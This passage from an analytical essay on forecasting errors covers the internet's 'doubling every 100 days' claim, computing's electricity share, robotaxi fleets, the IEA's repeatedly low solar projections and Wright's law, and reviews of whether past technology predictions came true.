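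The claim was accurate in 1995 and 1996, when traffic doubled every three or four months and grew about a hundredfold in all. Growth then returned to its earlier rate, but people kept repeating the claim for years, even when they had better numbers. In March 2000, the chairman of the London Internet Exchange said that its traffic doubled about every hundred days, but the exchange's own statistics showed that the latest doubling had taken more than 200 days.

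In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce published a report saying that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, and credited the estimate to UUNET, a large backbone company owned by WorldCom. In *off-topic*, a discussion on a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the figure to Mike O'Dell of UUNET and argued that it originally described network capacity. He found that O'Dell's later statements were about the capacity of UUNET's own network. At the end of 2000, O'Dell wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold.

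Yu (2010), in *off-topic*, remembered the claim as being about UUNET's own traffic over a limited period, and thought it unfair to accuse anyone of misleading the public on purpose. Either way, people applied one company's figure to the whole internet.

The confusion between traffic and capacity helps explain how the claim encouraged investment. If capacity grows eightfold a year while traffic only doubles, a network has 64 times as much capacity per unit of traffic after three years. Building that way would be reckless, but anyone who believed that traffic was growing 12.5-fold a year would have thought even eightfold growth in capacity too slow. Techdirt's *The Internet Was Never Growing So Fast* names people at WorldCom as the claim's biggest proponents and says that many others based their own predictions on it. Companies that wanted to raise money for new cables could also cite a government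 report.

### Computing's share of electricity

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" in Forbes. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) reprints the article along with an argument between Mills and Lovins, an energy analyst who thought it badly wrong. Huber and Mills wrote that it took about a pound of coal to create, package, store and move two megabytes of data. They thought it reasonable to project that "half of the electric grid" would be powering the digital economy within a decade. RMI, the research group that Lovins co-founded, says the underlying paper put the internet's share of American electricity at 8% in 1998 and was written for a group funded by coal interests.

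*Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), by Jonathan Koomey and other researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, replaced Mills's assumptions with measured data and better estimates, which cut the total by about a factor of eight. That would make the internet's share in 1998 about 1%. Trellis reports Koomey's later finding that data centers used about 2% of American electricity in 2010.

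Compared with that 2%, the forecast was 25 times too high, a log error of −1.4. The comparison is a little unfair to Huber and Mills, whose digital economy also included equipment in homes and offices. Taken as a rough guide, though, it shows that the starting point accounts for a factor of eight of the error and the forecast growth for a factor of about three. As with internet traffic, most of the error was in the estimate of the present, which measurement could have corrected immediately.

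Forecasts that started with better data were also too high. According to UC Santa Barbara's description of a 2020 study by Masanet, Koomey and colleagues, earlier forecasters overestimated data centers' energy use because they did not foresee how much companies would move work to shared cloud computers or run several virtual machines on one physical machine.

### Driverless cars

In April 2019, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) on the road the following year. Tesla had none in 2020. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, was also optimistic. In March 2018, it announced a plan with Jaguar Land Rover to build up to 20,000 cars for its service in the first two years of production.

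Waymo, now the clear leader in the United States, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put the number at 4,000 to 4,500, in 15 metropolitan areas. Six years after the million robotaxis Musk forecast were due, the leading company had about one for every 250 in his forecast.

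Driverless cars are no longer a failed technology. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Its cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger, so the number of vehicles and the miles they cover both overstate how much transport the service provides.

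Waymo now wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, about the number it once hoped to get from Jaguar alone. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports an intermediate target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would require doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Waymo has raised $5 billion in debt, so it can buy cars more easily than it could in 2018, but the target is still a company's forecast of its own growth, and the industry has a poor record with such forecasts.

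### Why these forecasts were too high

Neither construction nor regulation separates the technologies that were forecast too high from those forecast too low. Most of the overestimated ones needed a lot of construction. Reactors, hydrogen plants and Picturephone lines are slow to build, and their builders need money long before they have customers. But mobile-phone companies also had to build a great deal, and forecasters underestimated mobile phones. Regulators were involved there too. The first commercial cellular service began twelve years after AT&T submitted its cellular design to the FCC, and the forecasts made in that period were still too low.

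Cost is a better guide. Mobile phones and calls became much cheaper, so people who would never have paid the original price became customers. Reactors and electrolysers became more expensive, and the Picturephone stayed expensive until AT&T gave up on it. Odenweller and Ueckerdt suggest one reason for the difference. Manufacturers can make modular products in large numbers and learn from each batch, as they did with the panels for solar power, which forecasters underestimated. Large plants designed for one site are much more likely to run late and over budget. Electrolysers are partly modular, but the plants around them need custom work.

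Falling costs cannot explain the errors about internet traffic and computing's electricity use, because both involved equipment that was improving quickly. Those errors arose because people repeated a growth rate or a starting level without checking it. Forecasters can reduce the risk of that mistake by finding good data on the present, but nobody in 1975 had data on what a reactor would cost in 1990.

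The forecasters' interests also matter, but an interest in growth doesn't always produce a high forecast. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted utilities to buy reactors, hydrogen developers wanted subsidies, and the coal industry had reason to welcome a forecast of huge demand for electricity, so all of them stood to gain from a high number. Motorola and Ericsson had just as much to gain from a growing mobile market, but their forecasts were too low. A company that is already selling can look good by beating a low target. People who need money or permission before they can start have more reason to forecast high, as do military agencies that overestimate an enemy's weapons when their budgets are at stake.

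### Late technologies and small ones

A technology whose forecast was ten times too high may reach the forecast level later, or never. The table lists each error with what has happened since or what forecasters now expect.

| Forecast | Log error when due | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million Picturephones by 1980 | No finite value | Video calls spread after 2003, over the internet |
| 3,600 GW of nuclear power by 2000 | −1.0 | 377 GW at the end of 2024 |
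| Internet traffic up 2,000-fold in three years | −2.4 | The same rise takes 11 years at one doubling a year |
| Half of US electricity for computing by about 2009 | −1.4 | Data centers could pass 9% by 2030 |
| 1 million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | No finite value | Waymo had about 4,000 in October 2026 |
| 4.3 GW of new green hydrogen capacity in 2023 | −1.2 | 422 GW announced for 2030 |

Nuclear power has stayed far below its forecasts. Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections* (2025) gives the IAEA's current high case as 992 GW by 2050, little more than a quarter of what the agency once thought most likely for 2000. Even in that case, if capacity ever reaches the old forecast, it will do so more than fifty years late.

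Computing's share of electricity also remains far below the forecast, even with the construction of AI data centers. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, estimates that data centers could use more than 9% of American electricity by 2030, according to Latitude Media. At 9%, the share would still be less than a fifth of what Huber and Mills expected two decades earlier.

The Picturephone can go in either category. Video calling caught on later than forecast, once people could use computers and phones they already owned, while AT&T's own product only ever had a tiny market. Someone who had invested in the equipment would have lost the whole investment, even though the idea eventually succeeded.

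Robotaxis now look likely to arrive later than forecast. Growing from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 in 14 months means roughly quadrupling the fleet each year. At that rate, Waymo would reach a million vehicles around the end of 2030, ten years after Musk's date. A company is very unlikely to keep up that pace with physical vehicles, so the delay will probably be longer, and the fleet may level off well below a million.

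It is too soon to classify green hydrogen. Most of the capacity that missed its 2023 date was officially delayed rather than cancelled, but a developer can spend years calling a project delayed before admitting that it won't be built. Electrolyser prices and the number of signed purchase contracts would be better indicators of the industry's eventual size than project announcements.

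## Solar power, where forecasts were too low year after year

Solar power is the best-measured case of a technology that forecasters underestimated. Nearly every year since 2002, the International Energy Agency (IEA) has projected annual solar additions, the generating capacity that the world installs in a year, measured in gigawatts (GW). By contrast, the forecasts for mobile phones and nuclear power came from many organizations at irregular intervals, and they often counted different things. The IEA's annual World Energy Outlook has become the standard source of energy projections. The IEA is separate from the IAEA, which overestimated nuclear power.

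### The IEA's record

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, has spent years charting the IEA's solar projections against actual additions. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy's rapid growth* (2017) describes an early version that used 13 outlooks. The line for actual additions climbs steeply, and the projections branch off it almost horizontally. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest data, then projected little or no growth in annual additions.

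| Published | IEA projection of annual additions | Actual additions | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2010 | 1 to 5 GW in 2015 | 50 GW in 2015 | 10 to 50 |
| Early 2016 | About 50 GW a year, levelling off from 2017 | 605 GW in 2025 | 12 |
| 2018 | About 100 GW a year for two decades | 605 GW in 2025 | 6 |
| 2022, net-zero scenario | A peak of 657 GW in 2040 | 605 GW in 2025 | Not yet due |
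| October 2025 | About 600 GW a year, 2025–2030 | 605 GW in 2025 | Not yet due |
| November 2025 | 540 to 650 GW a year on average to 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 | Not yet due |
| November 2026 | About 600 GW a year, 2026–2031 | No full year yet | Not yet due |

The projections for 2015 come from *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017) in Unearthed, a Greenpeace publication that is hardly neutral. But *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2025), a yearly review from the European Commission's research center, also found that the outlooks were always well below the actual market. The projection from early 2016 comes from Business Insider India's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024).

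The world added 605 GW of solar capacity in 2025, according to IEA data reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). That is already more than the 540 GW a year the agency projected in the lower of two scenarios in its 2025 outlook, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The scenario would have the market shrink by about a tenth and stay at that level for a decade.

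When a forecaster projects no growth, the error grows as fast as the market does. The projection from early 2016 was twelve times too low after nine years, so its log error grew by about 0.12 a year. That is nearly twice the rate for the mobile-phone forecasts of 1982 and 1995, which included some growth.

Other organizations' counts for 2025 are higher than the IEA's 605 GW. Elshurafa's *Trends in global solar photovoltaic installation in 2025* gives 647 GW, from the research group Ember, and *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026), from the agency-affiliated research program IEA-PVPS, gives 698 GW. One reason for the differences is that some countries report the maximum output of the panels and others report the smaller amount that the grid connection can carry. The 15% gap between 605 and 698 GW makes no difference to errors of six- or twelvefold, but it does matter for the agency's 2022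 net-zero scenario, a path to eliminating the world's net emissions by 2050. By the highest count, the world passed that scenario's peak 15 years early.

### Whether the scenarios are forecasts

The IEA replies to its critics that its long-term scenarios are not forecasts. *World Energy Outlook 2024* (IEA, 2024) describes the Stated Policies Scenario as giving a sense of the energy sector's "direction of travel", based on current policies, market data and costs. Birol, the agency's head, wrote in *This global coalition is helping secure a sustainable energy future* (2019) that the outlook examines the consequences of "different courses of action or inaction". On this view, the scenario is not mistaken if solar additions exceed it because governments later did more for solar than they had promised.

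The reply can't explain errors this large, though it could explain why they all run one way if governments kept strengthening their support. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* compared the scenarios in the 2017 and 2018 outlooks. Much more aggressive policies only about doubled annual installations by 2040 relative to the agency's central scenario, to roughly 200 GW a year in the 2018 outlook. The world added three times as much in 2025 without adopting anything like those policies. By the agency's own modeling, stronger policy accounts for at most a factor of two in the sixfold error, and something else has to account for the remaining factor of three.

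The IEA also publishes a medium-term renewables outlook, which it does call a forecast, and this was too low as well. PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* (2019) suggested that the outlook should carry a warning notice. In 2021 the agency raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by a quarter. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* reports that the agency's new figure for 2021 was nearly 40% above the one it had published a year earlier. However, the agency had made that earlier forecast near the start of the pandemic, when it expected far more disruption than there was.

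Commercial forecasters, who have no reason to assume that policy will stand still, made similar errors. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* gives two examples from 2019. BloombergNEF expected additions of 124 to 157 GW in 2021, and two years later it had raised the range to 160 to 209 GW. Wood Mackenzie expected annual additions through 2024 to peak at 120 to 125 GW. By Jäger-Waldau's count, the world installed 597 GW in 2024, nearly five times that forecast.

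Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022 and reported in pv magazine that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but that those for renewable electricity, and especially solar, were not. The three advocate a fully renewable energy system, and their group's research has about four times as much solar capacity in 2050 as the IEA's most ambitious scenario, so they have an interest in the IEA being wrong. But the contrast they found is what one would expect if the agency's methods worked for mature industries and failed for one that was changing quickly.

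### Wright's law

Koomey argued that the projections contradicted what people already knew about the cost of solar panels. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, proposed that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. This is Wright's law, and the resulting line on a graph is an experience curve:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

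Here a sets the starting cost and b sets how quickly it falls. Each doubling of total production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). According to Koomey, the cost of solar panels falls 20% to 25% per doubling, so b is about 0.32 to 0.42. If panels cost $1 a watt when the world had made 100 GW of them, they would cost 75 to 80 cents at 200 GW and 56 to 64 cents at 400 GW.

How fast the cost falls depends on how fast production grows. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) found in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the energy supplied by solar panels had grown by an average of 44% a year for 30 years. If cumulative production grew at the same rate, it doubled every 1.9 years, and Wright's law implies that costs fell by 11% to 14% a year. According to Farmer and Lafond, the actual average decline in panel costs since 1980 was about 10% a year.

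The IEA's flat projections do not fit with this. The world had about 500 GW of solar capacity in 2018. Adding 100 GW a year for two decades would increase that fivefold, or by 2.3 doublings, which should cut costs by 40% to 49%. Koomey asked why people would keep buying the same amount each year when the price had fallen so far. The agency seemed to assume that only policy drove demand. Even so, policies that had produced rapid growth for a decade should have produced some further growth if governments kept them in place.

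A forecaster who expects too little growth will also expect costs to fall too slowly, and the high cost forecast then seems to justify the low growth forecast. Way and colleagues point out that models can quickly amplify small errors when they calculate costs from deployment and deployment from costs, year after year. A technology that gets more expensive as people build more of it, as nuclear power did, would amplify errors in the other direction.

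Wright's law has a good forecasting record but is not obviously better than simpler rules. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies and found that Wright's gave the best forecasts. A generalized form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production, does about as well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors are highly correlated. Production of these technologies tends to grow at a steady rate for decades, so the two laws give nearly the same forecasts.

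Wright's law and Moore's law differ on whether buying panels makes them cheaper. Under Wright's law, a government that pays for more panels brings the price down sooner, whereas under Moore's law the price falls over time however many it buys. Way and colleagues prefer Wright's law partly because it fits the intuition that more effort produces more progress, but they accept that production does not directly cause costs to fall and only accompanies things that do, such as research.

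### Cost projections from models

Governments and the UN's climate panel rely on integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, the energy system and the climate together. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, made by nine teams with these models, of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year.

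Over ten years, the average projection of a 2.6% annual decline would leave costs at 77% of their starting level, while the actual 15% decline leaves them at 20%. The projected cost was 3.9 times the actual level, and even a projected decline of 6% a year would have given a cost 2.7 times the actual level. The forecast ratio for the average projection is about 0.26, which is below 1 because the forecast was of cost, and cost fell further than projected.

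This evidence is weaker than the number of projections makes it look, because all 2,905 came from nine teams in the same comparison project and cover one technology over one decade. Solar costs also fell unusually fast in that decade, so extrapolating the long-run decline of about 10% a year would still have given a figure 1.8 times too high. But it would have removed more than half of the log error, so most of the mistake came from ignoring a trend that was already three decades old.

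Many of the modelers built Wright's law into their models, then added limits that overrode it. One common limit was a floor cost, below which the price could not fall. They added limits because many of these models select the cheapest energy system assuming perfect knowledge of future costs, and so might otherwise install solar panels faster than anyone could build them. But floor costs and limits on growth can only make solar look more expensive and less common, so mistakes in setting them all push the projections in the same direction. Way and colleagues show that actual costs repeatedly fell below the floors that modelers had set, and they know of no evidence that such floors exist. Koomey recalls finding three layers of similar limits on wind power in a US government model in 1999, which restricted its growth even when the researchers added a high carbon tax.

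Way and colleagues found that cost projections from the models and the IEA were consistently too high even in scenarios with the most aggressive climate policies and the fastest innovation. A forecast published in 2010 using Wright's law came much closer to the actual cost in 2020 than any of them. One good forecast picked out afterwards is weak evidence, but Way and colleagues' own version of the method has also done well in backtests on about 50 technologies. In 2025 *Clean technology cost projections* still described many projections for solar power and batteries as overly pessimistic.

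### Models against experts

Asking experts directly has worked even less well. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert elicitation, which uses structured surveys of specialists, with four statistical methods based on Wright's law or Moore's law. They started each forecast from a date up to ten years in the past and checked it against actual costs in 2019. The study covered six technologies, which CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists as nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser.

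The statistical methods' median forecasts were closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The experts were also overconfident. The actual cost should fall between a forecast's 5th and 95th percentiles nine times in ten, but it fell within the experts' ranges much less often than within the statistical ones. Expert forecasts have changed quickly in wind power, where specialists surveyed in 2020 put future costs 50% below what experts had predicted five years earlier, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*.

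But for five of the six technologies, both approaches gave median costs for 2019 that were too high. The exception may well be nuclear power, whose costs have tended to rise. Meng and colleagues think the likely explanation is structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy, social pressure and the market. This would explain the errors in the statistical forecasts in particular, because projecting past progress forward gives costs that are too high when progress speeds up.

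It also means that the five errors are not independent, since the same policies and market forces may have made wind, solar and electrolysers cheaper in the same decade. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, senior author Laura Diaz Anadon also warns that the period is short and the technologies are correlated. Her co-author Elena Verdolini says it remains to be seen whether progress will continue to outpace the forecasts.

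### The slowdown in 2025 and 2026

The IEA still projects that annual solar installations will stay nearly flat. *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (pv magazine, 2025) reports a forecast of about 3,600 GW of new capacity over six years, and *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports the same total for the six years from 2026. The agency's past forecasts were too low, which might lead readers to assume that the real figure will be several times higher.

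This time other forecasters also expect little growth, at least in the short run. According to IEA-PVPS, the market grew by 93% in 2023, about 30% in 2024 and 16% in 2025. pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW in 2025* reports that the industry's European trade body expects additions to fall in 2026 and recover in 2027. Jäger-Waldau (2026) found that expectations for 2026 ranged from a shrinking market to single-digit growth. The previous year's review forecast growth of around 20% for 2025, which proved too high.

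Solar panels in the same region all produce most of their electricity at the same time of day, so each new one lowers the price the others get for their electricity. Batteries help, but there are too few. pv magazine's *Solar slowing* (2026) reports BloombergNEF's estimate that the batteries due for installation in 2026 could store only about 43 minutes of peak output from that year's 640 GW of new panels. BloombergNEF's models project that solar will supply just over 30% of the world's electricity in 2050, limited by cheap coal and gas. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, which extrapolates from how solar has spread in individual countries, gives a median of 21% and a 5% chance of more than 47%.

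Solar supplied just over 8% of the world's electricity in 2025, so its share cannot grow more than about twelvefold, and most forecasters expect it to grow two- to fourfold. A forecast made today therefore has much less room to be too low than one made in 2002, which could be too low by a factor of fifty. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer think the market may reach 3,000 GW a year in the 2030s, five times its present size. If they are right, the IEA's forecast is too low again. If the market has nearly reached its ceiling, the flat projection that the IEA has made every year for two decades will finally be correct.

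### What solar shows about other technologies

Way and colleagues divide technologies into a large group whose costs, after inflation, stay roughly constant and a small group, including solar panels, whose costs fall exponentially. Oil, coal and gas cost about as much now as they did 140 years ago, and equipment for capturing carbon dioxide has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. Transistors and optical fibers are in the small group and improved even faster than solar panels, by as much as 40% to 50% a year. Solar's record is a good reason to distrust cautious forecasts for the small group, but it is weak evidence about the large one.

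It would help to know in advance which group a new technology will join. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customizing, instead of guessing its future cost. Researchers then match these ratings to the rates at which costs fell for similar products. For solar panels, onshore wind and a type of solar plant that concentrates sunlight, 83% to 100% of actual costs were within the method's ranges. The researchers already knew these technologies' history, so the results don't show that the method works on new ones.

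Factories mass-produce solar panels to a few standard designs, which is much less true of reactors or hydrogen plants. The same panel can go on a roof or into a plant of several gigawatts. Buyers can start small and risk little, so adoption can spread quickly. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* notes that this also makes the growth of such technologies especially hard to project.

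Governments also subsidized solar power for decades, starting when panels were much too expensive to compete. This produced the early doublings in cumulative production that made panels cheap. Even a forecaster in 2002 who fully trusted Wright's law would have had to guess how many panels governments would pay for. Subsidies were not enough on their own, since nuclear power also had them and became more expensive. But without subsidies, a technology that could have become as cheap as solar might never have sold enough to do so, and low forecasts for it would have looked accurate.

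## Whether the bias is real or an effect of which cases are remembered

Many people have concluded from past forecasts for mobile phones and solar power that forecasters underestimate new technology in general. They reason that the largest known errors of scale are underestimates, so forecasts for any new technology are probably too low. This follows only if the known errors are a fair sample of all forecasts, an assumption that people who make the argument seldom mention.

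Quartz drew a similar rule from a list of famous failed predictions. It concluded that experts tend to be right about the direction of change but systematically wrong about its pace, form and social consequences. In one of its examples, people expected the early telephone to be used mainly to broadcast music and lectures. The examples may all be accurate, but a list of failures can't show how often experts fail, because it leaves out the predictions that were right.

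Clark, Robert and Hampton argue for the opposite bias in *The Technology Effect*. They propose that people who constantly see technology advance come to associate it with success, so decision makers expect too much from it.

### Whether the largest errors are underestimates

On a log scale, the largest known errors are overestimates. The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days was about 250 times too high after three years, and the forecasts of a million Picturephones and a million Tesla robotaxis were even further off. By comparison, AT&T's forecast of mobile subscribers was 121 times too low, and the IEA's early solar projections were up to 50 times too low.

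Underestimates look larger when people measure errors by subtraction, though, and they are probably also easier to remember. Almost everyone who hears about the forecast of 900,000 subscribers owns a mobile phone, so the mistake is obvious and a little funny. Few people have seen a Picturephone, so the mistaken forecasts for it are less memorable. Many other products must have sold so badly that nobody bothered to record how wrong their forecasts were.

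### Reviews of whether predictions came true

A fairer method is to choose a set of forecasts and check all of them, whatever happened to the technology. Researchers have done this several times since the 1970s, but most of these studies scored whether and when something happened, not how big it became.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions about technology and its effects with the outcomes. Experts did little better than anyone else, and expertise in the particular technology made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. If forecasters had a strong general tendency to expect too little change, the predictions of no change should have failed more often. Wise also found that people were significantly worse at predicting the effects of technologies than the technologies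 themselves.

Steven Schnaars, a business researcher who studied the Picturephone's failure, argued in *Megamistakes* (1989) that forecasters of growth markets had mostly expected too much, largely because new technology fascinated them.

The most closely studied list of predictions comes from a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. They named a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate the predictions. Muehlhauser (2017), who reviewed the exercise for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" A prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay". The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and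 the pervasive use of computers in business. Human hibernation and nuclear explosives for digging and mining were among the worst rated.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. The panel judged about 45% of the predictions accurate. Muehlhauser considers more charitable readings but concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. All their errors on this list were overpredictions, because it included only things they expected to happen.

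According to the economist John Kay, someone in 1966 who projected the historical pace of change in materials, transport and medicine would have greatly overestimated progress in those fields and underestimated only electronics. Yet Albright's panel rated the predictions about computers and communications as the most accurate on the list, with about 80% correct. Both can be true because the prediction that businesses everywhere would use computers was right but did not include the number of computers, which is where an underestimate would have been.

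Two reviews found no bias towards predicting events too early or too late. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful if it missed the event's date by no more than 30% of the forecast interval. Under this rule, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to 423 forecasts of ten years or more, including many about population and the economy.

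Mullins could calculate an error in years only for the 236 forecasts whose events had happened. The comparison therefore leaves out the other 187, which presumably include the worst overestimates, so it is weaker evidence against a general bias than it looks.

The gap matters most for the forecasts that came from surveying experts, nearly all of them from a 1964 report by RAND, an American research institute. Of 58 such forecasts, 19 came true, on average about six years earlier than the experts had expected. The other 39 had no date of arrival, in most cases presumably because the event had not happened, so anyone who looked only at the 19 would wrongly conclude that experts are too cautious. Vague wording may also explain some of the early arrivals. The report predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, but the bazooka was already in use in 1942.

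Kott and Perconti (2018) used a much more generous scoring rule in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 predictions for 2020 from five sources, one of them a novel, published between 1991 and 2000, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge them. A prediction counted as entirely true if anyone in a technologically developed country had a fully tested system, offered one for sale or used one even experimentally. Kott and Perconti chose this rule because they thought scoring adoption would confuse a technology's maturity with market conditions.

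At the other extreme, the programmer Dan Luu graded predictions strictly as written. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so that the choice of people did not depend on how accurate they had been. Most had made predictions too vague, too few or too distant to grade properly. Of the three Luu gave a percentage, Patrick Dixon scored highest and Michio Kaku lowest. The third, Ray Kurzweil, was reputed to be right 86% of the time, but Luu checked the list behind that figure and found only 7% of the predictions correct.

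| Review | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions from 1890–1940 | Had come true or was coming true | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations predicted in 1967 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts | Happened within 30% of the forecast interval | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
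| Mullins | 128 long-term technology forecasts | Same rule | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020 | A working system existed somewhere | 76%, with partial credit |
| Luu | Three futurists' predictions | True exactly as written | 3–10% |

Much of the variation comes from how the studies score forecasts. If a technology arrives ten years before the date in a 20-year forecast, Fye and colleagues would count the forecast as a failure, while Kott and Perconti would count it as a success. The samples also differ. Kott and Perconti left out predictions that were too vague to assess, while Luu looked at futurists who became known for bold predictions.

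None of the success rates measures errors of scale. Kott and Perconti's rule would count a 1980 prediction that Americans would have mobile phones in 2000 as fully correct, whether the forecaster expected 900,000 subscribers or 109 million. Mullins gives the example of a forecast that solar cells would be 40% efficient by 2005, when they had reached only 36%. Mullins would record it as partly realized, but the overall success rates do not distinguish an error that small from a tenfold one.

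In several of these reviews, forecasts about computing were more accurate than those about other fields. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 87% for technologies that collect or process information and 65% for those with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate, but could not explain why. Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computers had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable for years, so a forecaster could see where they were heading.

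Forecasts of computing's scale may not have been any better. Fast, steady improvement makes it easier to predict that something will become possible, because almost any reasonable growth rate eventually reaches the level required. But small errors in a high growth rate compound into huge errors of scale, so the field with the best record of predicting whether things happen could easily have one of the worst records of predicting their size.

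### Reviews that measured scale

Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked the "breakthrough technologies" that the editors of MIT's *Technology Review* named in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005. The editors chose ten a year and expected them to soon have a profound effect on the economy and on how people live and work. Funk left out seven technologies whose descriptions were too broad to match with sales data and looked up the market size of the rest, mostly for 2015.

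Of the remaining 33, only four had annual sales above $10 billion, and 14 had less than $100 million. The editors gave no numbers, so no forecast ratio can be calculated, but a market of less than $100 million is very hard to call a profound effect on the economy. Some of the technologies may only have been late. The 2001 choices tended to have larger markets than the 2005 ones, and natural language processing, the field behind today's chatbots, was on the list with sales of only $1 billion to $5 billion when Funk checked.

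Funk also found eight technologies with sales above $10 billion that the magazine had never put on its list, even after 2005, including smartphones ($400 billion) and cloud computing ($175 billion). These omissions are the best reason not to treat the reviews as proof that forecasters expect too much. Leaving a technology off a list of breakthroughs amounts to a forecast that it will stay small, but a review that checks only the predictions people made will miss that underestimate. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not look for military technologies that appeared without being predicted, and they call this a profound limitation.

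But Funk found the eight omitted technologies by looking for successes in the business press. The magazine also correctly left out thousands of others that stayed small. Counting omissions properly would require a list of everything the editors could have chosen in 2001, which nobody has.

Pharmaceuticals have a better record to check because drug companies and their investors depend on sales forecasts. According to Fierce Pharma's *Forget drug sales forecasts*, researchers at the consultancy McKinsey compared 1,700 analysts' forecasts with the sales of 260 drugs launched between 2002 and 2011. *Spread the wings of uncertainty*, a forum post that quotes the study (Cha and colleagues, 2013), reports that more than 60% of the consensus forecasts missed peak revenue by more than 40%. The median forecast was within 4%, however, so the errors were widely scattered but showed almost no bias.

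The study also found that a significant number of forecasts were more than 160% too high. No forecast can be 160% too low, so that statistic alone would give a false impression of optimism. A forecast 160% too high is 2.6 times the outcome, which is a log error of −0.41. Even the misses the researchers singled out as extreme could therefore be much smaller than a factor of ten. *Commercial pharma forecasts are surprisingly inaccurate* (2020), published by IQVIA, which sells data and forecasting services to drug makers, reports that the average error fell only slowly with more data, from 71% a year before launch to 45% six years after it.

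The near-perfect median comes from a sample that includes only drugs that reached the market. Many others fail in clinical trials after analysts have estimated what they might earn. If the study had included those estimates without adjusting them for the risk of failure, the typical forecast would have been too high.

Forecasts of rail demand are clearly biased upward. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues, in *How (in)accurate are demand forecasts in public works projects?*, studied 210 transport projects in 14 countries. Nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high, by an average of 106%, which corresponds to a log error of about −0.3. Road forecasts were wrong by more than 20% about half the time, but actual traffic was on average only 9.5% higher than forecast, and they found no bias. Steins (2005), in *Most Public Works Forecasts Off By 100%*, reports that the sample had 27 rail and 183 road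 projects and that forecasts had not become more accurate in 30 years.

Railways, roads and most drugs are not new technologies, and their markets are much easier to put a limit on, because forecasters know roughly how many people have a disease or live along a railway line. Errors in these forecasts are therefore a poor guide to how often forecasts for a new technology will be wrong by a factor of ten. But they do show that forecasters don't always err in the same direction, even when estimating things as similar as trips by train and trips by car.

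### A hundred imaginary technologies

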